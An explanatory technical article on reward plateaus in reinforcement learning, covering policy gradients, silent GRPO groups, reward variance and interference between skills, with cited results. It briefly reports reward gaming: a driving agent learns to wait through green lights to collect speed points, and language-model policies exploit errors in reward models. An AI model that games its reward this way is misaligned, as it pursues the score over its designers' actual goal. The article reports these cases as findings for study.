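# Reward plateaus in reinforcement learning and the simplicity of reward functions

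## What a reward plateau is and what makes a reward function simple

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in some environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and a person usually writes it. Training often goes well for a while and then stalls, sometimes far below the best score the task allows, and this stall is called a reward plateau. People sometimes try a simpler reward function, on the theory that the complicated one has trapped the agent. But "plateau" and "simple" each have several meanings, and the remedy makes sense under only some of them.

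### The agent and its reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained an agent to drive a car along routes through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The environment is the simulated town with its traffic. Ten times a second, the agent receives a map-like view of the road from above and chooses an action, meaning how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, here a small neural network that outputs probabilities. Because of this, the agent can act differently in the same situation and learn which actions work better. One attempt at a route is an episode.

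At each step, the reward is the percentage of the route the car covered in that step. While the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit, it receives only a fraction of that reward. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a faultless drive has a return of 100, and an otherwise faultless drive that ends in a crash exactly halfway has a return of 49.

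Most algorithms also discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a point the car earns ten seconds from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the value of a situation as the return the agent can expect from there on, and an optimal policy as one that no other policy beats from any situation.

### How policy gradients work

Nobody tells the car which action was right. A policy gradient method lets the car drive, looks at the return that followed each action, and shifts the network's parameters so that actions which turned out better than usual become more probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimated direction of the shift as

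$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient of its logarithm makes that action more likely. $A_i$ is the advantage, the return after the action minus the policy's usual return from that situation. The sum divided by $N$ is the average over a batch of $N$ recorded steps.

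Suppose the car usually earns 40 more points after encountering a pedestrian, but this time it brakes and earns 55. The advantage is +15, so braking in that situation becomes more likely. If the car earns 40 whatever it does, the advantage is zero and the policy stays the same. Only differences in return change the policy, so adding a thousand points to every episode would not help the car learn.

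The formula holds exactly only for driving that the current policy produced. After one update the recorded drives are slightly out of date, but throwing them away would waste a lot of simulation, so Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) reuses them. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as two loops. In the outer loop the current policy collects data in many simulators at once, and in the inner loop the algorithm makes several passes over that data.

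To keep reused data from changing the policy too much, PPO compares each action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it. With a typical setting, once a good action has become more than 20% more likely, a rule called clipping stops that piece of data from raising the probability further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping was negative because the agent did far worse than random on one task.

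PPO also needs a second network to estimate the reward the policy usually gets from a situation, because the advantage depends on that estimate. For a language model, the second network is typically about as big as the model. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't need this network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a scorer grades each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage.

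Many current runs score answers with a program, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose the program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers in a group of eight are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

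### Three things people call a plateau

Sometimes a plateau is temporary, and the learning curve stays nearly level for a while before climbing again. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines the word this way, as a slow stretch after which learning speeds up. More training gets the agent past this kind of plateau, though it may take a lot.

A ceiling is a level of performance that more training does not raise. Researchers can estimate one by fitting a flattening curve to data from a training run. A ceiling depends on the whole training setup, not just the task or the reward. Beukman and colleagues trained a policy to control 512 different simulated robot bodies until its performance leveled off. They then reloaded the stalled agent and changed only how strongly the algorithm kept the policy close to its recent versions. Learning resumed at once with the same reward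 function.

"Plateau" can also mean a region of behaviour where the reward is constant. This kind of plateau is a property of the reward and exists whether or not anyone trains an agent on it. Suppose the car gets one point for arriving and nothing otherwise. A car that stalls after ten metres and a car that misses the last turning both get 0, so the agent has no way to prefer the second. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, compares a right-or-wrong reward to a cliff, flat at the top and bottom with a wall in between.

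A plateau can be a problem even if it isn't perfectly flat. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies a simplified language model that earns reward only for its final result. The paper proves that on problems beyond a critical length, the model starts at chance and its policy gradient shrinks exponentially as the problems get longer.

A flat region can cause a temporary stall if the agent eventually escapes by chance, or an effective ceiling if it never does. A run can also hit a ceiling with no flat region nearby. The learning curve alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

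In the GRPO runs in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), average accuracy on held-out cases rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 steps, but only to 25.4% by step 300, when the runs ended. In well over half of the groups, all the answers got equal rewards, so a flat region in the reward function is a plausible cause of the slowdown. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the runs were too short to show whether accuracy would have risen further with more training.

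### Training reward, task metric and best attainable score

So far, "the score" has referred to three different quantities. The training reward is what the agent receives and the algorithm tries to increase. The task metric is what the designer cares about. For the car, this is the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The best attainable score is the highest value of the task metric that any policy could reach in that environment.

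Two reasonable-looking measures of driving can disagree. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a driving agent that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. In one configuration, Roach completed 90% of its routes on average but had a driving score of only 33, because it kept hitting things and breaking rules. Jaeger and colleagues' own best agent completed 82% and scored 64.

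The invented numbers below show how the training reward and the metric can diverge during a single run. In this example, the reward adds up points for speed, position and heading, and the best attainable driving score is 92.

| Change between two checkpoints | Training return | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| The car learns to sit through green lights | 400 → 650 | 30 → 30 |
| The car slows at junctions, losing speed points and gaining position points, and crashes less | 500 → 500 | 30 → 48 |
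| The car already drives about as well as the simulator permits | 880 → 882 | 91 → 91 |

A designer who watched only the return would mistake the useless change at the lights for progress and might well stop the run during the useful change at the junctions.

Roach's reward included points for matching a target speed. The target at a red light was zero, so a stationary car earned all of those points. Jaeger and colleagues found that the car sometimes stayed stopped through a short green phase to wait for the next red.

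Verma describes the language-model equivalent. If a model earns separate points for formatting its answer correctly, the format reward can reach its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

The last row of the table describes a plateau that needs no fix. Verma's runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, levelled off at 94–95%, which Verma interprets as the model having little left to gain. Judging such cases requires an estimate of the best attainable score, which is often below the maximum. In nuPlan, a simulator that replays real traffic, simulation errors usually make a perfect 100 unattainable. Replaying the recorded human drive scores 93.5. That is not a strict limit, since Jaeger and colleagues scored 93.9 with a version of their agent whose reward they had tuned to the benchmark.

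### What "simple" can mean

A reward function can be simple in that it has few terms, few weights to tune, or a short description. It can also be simple in that it is sparse, giving feedback rarely, often only on success, whereas a dense reward gives feedback at many steps. People tend to assume that a reward function that is simple in one of these ways is also simple in the others.

Complicated reward functions are typically weighted sums. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) divides the terms into base terms, which help the agent learn the goal, and constraint terms, which specify how it should behave while pursuing that goal. The weights set how much of one term the agent should give up to gain more of another.

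*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) uses a driving reward with three main parts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) writes it as the speed term plus half the distance term plus half the heading term. The formula fits on one line, but the distance and heading terms need a precomputed ideal path, and the speed term needs hand-written rules for the right speed near every traffic light and obstacle. The speed term for Roach, another driving agent, also depended on a rule-based obstacle detector. The detector counted cars in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, so Roach learned to slow down for them on the motorway. Roach's designers found that the term helped training substantially, but still wanted to replace it with something "less artificial".

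By comparison, a reward equal to minus the car's distance from its destination has one term, no weights and a one-line description. It is also dense, because it changes with every metre the car moves closer or farther away.

A sparse reward can be simple to state but hard to compute. One example is giving one point for a correct answer when a program has to find that answer in a page of free text. Verma recommends making the model put its final answer in a fixed slot, refusing to guess when the slot is missing, and comparing values with a dedicated maths library, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. In one of Verma's evaluations, a crude checker picked up intermediate numbers from unfinished working and made a trained model look broken. With longer answers and a strict checker, the model scored 90.5%.

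| Reward | Terms | Weights to tune | What it rests on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus distance to the destination | One | None | A distance measure | Every step |
| One point for a correct answer | One | None | An answer checker | Only at the end |
| Speed, distance and heading | Three | Several | An ideal path and speed rules | Every step |
| Route completion, from Jaeger and colleagues | One, with penalties | Penalty sizes | A route and a list of infractions | Every step |

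Jaeger and colleagues call the route-completion reward simple, although it is neither sparse nor especially short, since the penalties need their own list. It is simple because it has no separate goals that the car can trade against one another, such as giving up speed points to collect position points. For thinking about plateaus, the most useful definition of a simple reward is one with few terms and few trade-offs to tune, whether it is sparse or dense.

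A dense reward, one that arrives at every step, can still fail to distinguish one failed episode from another. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compares two one-term rewards for it, a positive reward at the goal and a penalty of 1 for every step before it. In a version with a deeper valley, the penalty gave the agent a signal on every move, and finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck. Presumably the agent came to rate the moves it had tried below those it had not. But with this penalty, any two failed episodes of the same length have the same return, so a method that only compares whole episodes, as GRPO does, would learn nothing from them.

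Designers mostly have good reasons for adding terms to a reward. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) points out that in principle a reward only has to specify the task, but in practice people often need to add hints about how to do it. Rewards with these added terms are called shaped rewards. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) discusses an older observation by Kober, Bagnell and Peters that simpler rewards tend to make learning harder. Sparse rewards are often easy to state accurately but hard to learn from, while dense ones give more feedback but are harder to get right.

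Simplifying a reward function can remove a trap that keeps the agent from improving, but it can also remove the hints that got the agent that far. Beukman and colleagues got a stalled agent improving again without changing its reward, so the reward may not have caused the stall. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that the reward function is at fault or that a simpler one would help.

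## Flat gradients when rewards barely differ

A policy gradient method learns only from differences in return, so the policy hardly changes when everything the agent is likely to do earns about the same, even if a much better action exists. In the simplest example, with one choice and two outcomes, a few lines of algebra give the whole learning curve.

### One choice that succeeds or fails

Suppose a model answers one question over and over, getting 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model has a single parameter, $\theta$, and answers correctly with probability

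$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

This is the two-option version of softmax, the function that language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. The expected reward is just $p$, so the gradient is the slope of $p$:

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.0099 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time.

Gradient flow is an idealised kind of training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, $\theta$ moves at a speed equal to the gradient. The growth of $p$ depends on that speed and on how much $p$ responds when $\theta$ moves, and both equal $p(1-p)$:

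$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{dp}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

A low success rate therefore slows learning twice over. A model at 1% improves about 640 times more slowly than a model at 50%. Integrating gives the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to 50%:

$$T=\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

From $p_0=0.01$ this is about 108 time units, and from $p_0=0.001$ it is about 1,013. The first term dominates when $p_0$ is small, so a model that starts with a tenth of the success probability takes almost ten times as long.

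Most of the time is spent at the beginning. Going from 1% to 2% takes 51 of the 108 units, while going from 10% to 50% takes only 13. On a graph this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, even though the reward and the algorithm stayed the same.

With more than two options, the gradient has the same structure. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient for the raw score of action $a$ as

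$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's current probability, $r(a)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An action that the policy almost never takes gets almost no push, however large its reward. (If right and wrong answers each have their own raw score, both scores move, which halves the times above.)

### Groups that all fail or all succeed

In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples, and with GRPO the estimate for a question is zero whenever all its answers get the same reward. If the model has a 1% chance of success and writes eight answers, all eight fail with probability $0.99^8$, or 92%. The estimate is also zero for a question the model always solves. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers will all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$.

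When a group does contain both right and wrong answers, the size of the update depends on how evenly they split. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with $k$ right answers out of $G$, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right and 0.33 when one is, so a single right answer still produces a fairly strong update.

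In very large groups, GRPO's average gradient in the one-parameter example is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$ that is ten times as large, and raising the success rate from 1% to 50% would take about 20 time units instead of 108. Practical group sizes lose much of this advantage. With eight answers and a 5% success rate, Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update is 54% of its large-group value.

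Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups would be on real problems using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would be silent, and even with 64 answers, 17% would be. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 on another 7.2%. If its true success rates on these problems were exactly 0% and 100%, groups of any size would be silent on them.

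In a simulated training run on problems of similar difficulty, the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as the model mastered more of the problems. A model can therefore run out of useful problems when they are too easy for it, as well as when they are too hard.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether silent groups cause a stall. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on GSM8K problems with a right-or-wrong reward. In one run with four answers per question, 54.75% of the groups they logged were all wrong and 14.5% were all right. They then changed how the algorithm used the rewards without changing the reward function.

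| Training for 200 steps | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Four answers, compared with the group average | 28.4% |
| Eight answers, compared with the group average | 81.7% |
| Four answers, always +1 for right and −1 for wrong | 73.8% |

The last method produces a nonzero update even for a silent group. Both changes ended the stall, so silent groups are a convincing explanation for it. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. A score of 25.5% on grade-school maths is very low for a recent model of this size, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to present its answers in a form the checker accepts.

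*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two GRPO variants and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with only wrong answers and the model's relative performance. This evidence is weaker, because a model that performs worse for any reason fails more problems.

### Reward variance and learning speed

Many rewards have more than two values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score a language model's outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure how well a reward separates the outputs a policy is likely to produce. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$ drawn from the policy, the reward variance is

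$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\bigr]$$

In words, this is half the average squared difference in reward between two independent outputs. For the right-or-wrong question, it equals $p(1-p)$.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) showed that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, and that the same holds under PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, but this doesn't help prompts with near-zero gradients, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the batch's gradient.

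A small gradient at the start might not matter if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$\text{constant}\times\bigl(\text{average initial reward variance}\bigr)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the training reward, so a flat training reward slows improvement in both. The bound can also greatly underestimate the waiting time. In the right-or-wrong example, going from $p_0=0.01$ to $p_0=0.001$ multiplies the bound by 2.1 but the actual waiting time by 9.4.

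Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow, and a very inaccurate one that makes it fast. The invented example below shows how this can happen.

| Output | Current probability | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
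|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor answer | 49.5% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fair answer | 49.5% | 0.001 | 0 |
| Good answer | 1% | 0.002 | 1 |

The accurate reward uses nearly all of its range on gibberish that the model never writes. The inaccurate reward orders only half of the pairs correctly, but it rates the good answer far above everything else. At the start of training, it raises the good answer's score about 630 times as fast as the accurate reward does.

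These theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The bound on learning time covers any language model that picks tokens with softmax, although its constant depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to parameter changes. The theorem about accuracy also assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible output. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers.

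The experiments used ordinary networks and sampled gradients. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. A strong reward model served as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five other reward models to imitate it, and also made a copy of the true reward that kept the same ranking but had smaller differences. They put all of the original rewards on a common scale to make the comparison fair.

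| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on outputs from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squashed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squashed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy exploited their errors.

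After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward. These figures come from a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but flat, so they don't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

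A second set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed between policies. One model's rewards had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that scaling didn't change the pattern. Sampling noise can exceed a tiny gradient, and scaling amplifies both. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar weakness. Four answers scoring 0.500 and four scoring 0.501 get the same advantages as four zeros and four ones, so an error of a thousandth in the scores can determine what the model learns.

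### Getting stuck on a mediocre option

A policy can also stall after improving quickly. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, so its average reward is 0.149. Multiplying each action's probability by its advantage gives a push of 0.0085 for the best action and 0.038 for the second best.

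The policy therefore shifts toward the second-best action. Once it chooses that action most of the time, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the best action beats the average by only 0.1 instead of 0.85. The best action has also become less likely. In Mei and colleagues' simulation, the policy needed more than 7,000 steps to escape the plateau. When they swapped the two starting probabilities, giving the best action 5% and the second best 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 steps.

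Softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best action in problems like this. Mei and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps, the policy's shortfall from the best reward is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action ever has. If $c$ is 0.001, the bound is a million divided by $t$, which is too loose to be useful until $t$ is very large. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that training with sampled gradients has the same weakness.

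Learning can be far slower in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The policy starts by choosing every action equally often and has exact gradients. Even so, the time to learn each main situation is at least roughly the time for the situation two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one situation takes 1,000 steps, then, ignoring constants, the one two places later takes at least about 32,000 and the one four places later at least about 5.6 million. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so it gives little evidence of how often such slow learning occurs.

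Training can stall this way even when it starts from a capable model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where the starting model needs no more than six attempts on average to produce a best answer. Basic policy gradient training then makes that answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises the whole time. The gradient fades, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare. This is again a worst case, with one prompt and a tabular policy.

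### When finer distinctions in the reward help

A policy learns from differences in reward among its own outputs, so adding detail to a reward helps only if it gives different scores to outputs the policy already produces. Suppose a model writes programs and gets a point only if all ten tests pass. Giving a tenth of a point per test creates useful differences if some of its failed programs pass three tests and others pass four. If none of its programs run, they all still get zero, and the model needs another way to reach a first success, such as easier problems.

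Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for wrong rewards in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from Razin's group. If two reward functions differ only on outputs that the starting policy is very unlikely to produce, training with either one gives nearly the same policy, even with exact gradients. The guarantee covers a fixed amount of training, and longer training requires those outputs to be rarer.

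Partial credit can also leave the policy stuck on a mediocre output. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long, and that under-rewarding a mediocre output can speed up learning. In Mei and colleagues' example, changing the second action's reward from 0.9 to 0 means that only the best action has a positive gradient at the start. Shang and colleagues also show in experiments that partial credit can hurt when the model is noticeably more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. A simple right-or-wrong reward may then work better, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

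Adding more terms to a reward can also make it flatter. If a score averages ten unrelated qualities that vary equally, its variance is a tenth of each one's, because high and low scores partly cancel out. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measures this with 16 answers per prompt, graded against a list of criteria. The combined score had a variance of 0.10, lower than that of any individual category of criteria. The model was not training during this measurement, so the result doesn't show whether the weaker signal slows learning.

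How flat a reward is also changes during training. If none of a model's programs run, a bonus for running without errors has no effect. The bonus becomes useful when a few programs run, and stops having any effect once they all do.

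## Interference between skills learned by one network

The stalls in the previous section arose from a single question or choice. But a network usually learns many skills with the same parameters, and an update that improves one skill can make another worse. Schaul and colleagues showed that this interference, combined with the weak signal from rare successes, can stall learning for a very long time. They named the effect ray interference because their plot of learning paths looked a little like a ray fish.

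### How one skill holds back another

Ray interference can occur when the objective is a sum of components,

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_k$$

where each $J_k$ is the agent's performance in one context or task, such as one room of a video game. The components must share parameters, and their gradients must partly oppose each other. The agent must also learn from data that its current policy produces, so that a skill it rarely gets right gives it little to learn from.

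When two skills interfere in one network, the skill that starts out ahead earns the most reward and dominates the updates, which make the other skill worse. Once the leading skill is nearly perfect, its gradient shrinks and the other skill can improve. By then the agent almost never succeeds at the other skill, so progress is extremely slow.

Schaul and colleagues make their definition of a plateau precise by describing it as a point on the learning curve where

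$$0\le\dot J\le\epsilon,\qquad \ddot J=0,\qquad \dddot J>0$$

Each dot stands for a rate of change over training time, so this is the point where learning is slowest. The number $\epsilon$ measures how flat the plateau is.

### Two skills and three parameters

The smallest example has two contexts and two actions. Imagine a car that should go at green lights and brake at red ones, and gets one point for the right action. Its policy has a parameter $\theta_1$ that matters only at green lights, a parameter $\theta_2$ that matters only at red lights, and a shared parameter $\theta_3$ for its general tendency to go. With $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the probabilities of acting correctly at green and red lights are

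$$J_1=\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3),\qquad J_2=\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$$

The gradients are

$$\nabla J_1=J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,0,1),\qquad \nabla J_2=J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,1,-1)$$

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

$$\rho=\frac{\nabla J_1\cdot\nabla J_2}{\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert\,\lVert\nabla J_2\rVert}=-\frac12$$

A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. Here the cosine is −1/2 for all parameter values, because the two gradients push $\theta_3$ in opposite directions. The car can still learn both skills perfectly by using $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

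Let $s_k$ stand for $J_k(1-J_k)$, the same slope as in the one-question example. Under gradient flow, the skills change at the rates

$$\dot J_1=2s_1^2-s_1s_2,\qquad \dot J_2=2s_2^2-s_1s_2$$

The first part of each formula is the skill's own progress, and the part after the minus sign is the damage from the other skill.

Suppose the car initially goes at 10% of green lights and brakes at 50% of red ones. Then $\dot J_1=-0.0063$ and $\dot J_2=0.1025$, so it gets worse at green lights while it quickly improves at red ones. Its success rate at green lights keeps falling until the car brakes at roughly 80% of red lights, by which point it goes at only about 8% of green ones.

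A more lopsided start can take the car close to $J_1=0.01$ and $J_2=0.99$. Both skills then change at a rate of about 0.0001, roughly a thousand times slower than the earlier improvement in braking. At the corner, where one skill is perfect and the other is at zero, learning stops. This corner and the opposite one are saddle points, which learning paths approach from some directions and leave in others.

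When both skills are poor, the weaker one gets worse whenever the stronger one is more than about twice as likely to succeed. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. They calculate that about 59% of starting points near zero on both skills lie in such a region, if the points are spread evenly in direction.

In their simulations, about 20% of runs crossed a very flat plateau, with $\epsilon$ at or below $10^{-5}$. Even a less flat plateau, with $\epsilon$ around $10^{-4}$, makes training take roughly ten times as long as when the two skills improve together.

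Adding more skills makes the problem worse. With eight contexts, the agent typically learned about three skills before its first plateau, then learned the rest one at a time, with a plateau between each. The plateaus grew exponentially longer. One possible reason is that the agent had been getting worse at the last skills throughout training.

### What removed the plateaus

Giving each context its own network removed the interference, and the very flat plateaus mostly disappeared. They also disappeared when the agent collected its data by choosing actions uniformly at random, because it then kept seeing successes at the weaker skill.

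Supervised learning, which shows the network the right action in every context, worked too. The gradients still have a cosine of −1/2, but their size is proportional to $1-J_k$ instead of $J_k(1-J_k)$, so the weakest skill has the largest gradient. The table compares the rates of change at three points.

| Success at green, red | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | +0.0081, +0.0081 | +0.081, +0.081 |
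| 10%, 50% | −0.0063, +0.1025 | +0.117, +0.025 |
| 1%, 99% | +0.0001, +0.0001 | +0.0195, −0.0096 |

In the last row, supervised learning gives up a little of the strong skill and improves the weak one about 200 times as fast.

Making the network deeper or wider did not change the pattern, but all these results come from tiny problems. Schaul and colleagues suspected that ray interference explains plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them, but they didn't test this. They also pointed out that some agents learn many tasks together without visible plateaus.

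### Tests in language models

A language model learning from a mixture of easy and hard problems looks like a natural case of ray interference. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 maths problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. In another run, they added 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The mixed run improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below the run without easy problems. When the added problems were even easier, the model ended up solving fewer of the hard ones.

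They then trained the model on just one easy and one hard problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. A related easy problem slowed learning far less, although the model was about equally good at both easy problems beforehand. This fits ray interference well, but the experiment was very small, and they measured relatedness by how similar the problems' wording was, not their gradients.

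Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked at how training on one problem affects others. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ changes by about

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $A(x,y)$ is the advantage. Calculating this for every pair would be too expensive, so the researchers tracked the probabilities of correct answers that the model had written before training.

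As average accuracy rose, those answers became less likely. After about 300 steps, the model could also solve fewer problems within 256 attempts than it could originally. This loss is hard to explain by the model settling on one correct method out of several, though that could explain why the answers became less likely. Clipping and a penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the decline.

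*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, suggests that interference from easy problems is not the whole explanation. The researchers sorted maths problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each group. The copies trained only on hard problems barely improved on them. Hard problems could still interfere with one another, but the researchers propose a different cause. RLVR changed the networks they examined so little that a linear approximation around the starting parameters predicted their outputs well. The model therefore keeps relying on the features it already has, which may not suit hard problems.

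They did find interference in the other direction. As one copy trained on hard problems for 2,048 steps, it solved more and more test problems that the original model couldn't solve, but gradually forgot how to solve easy ones.

### Problems that stay unsolved despite correct answers

Models don't improve on some problems even when they occasionally earn reward for them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) defines a problem as hard if the model initially solves it in fewer than 10% of attempts. It defines a hard problem as unlearnable if the model answers it correctly at least once during training but still succeeds in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts once the model's validation performance has levelled off.

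They trained each model three times on maths problems. The table gives shares of the hard problems, where a problem counts as unlearnable or learned only if all three runs gave that result.

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct answer in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

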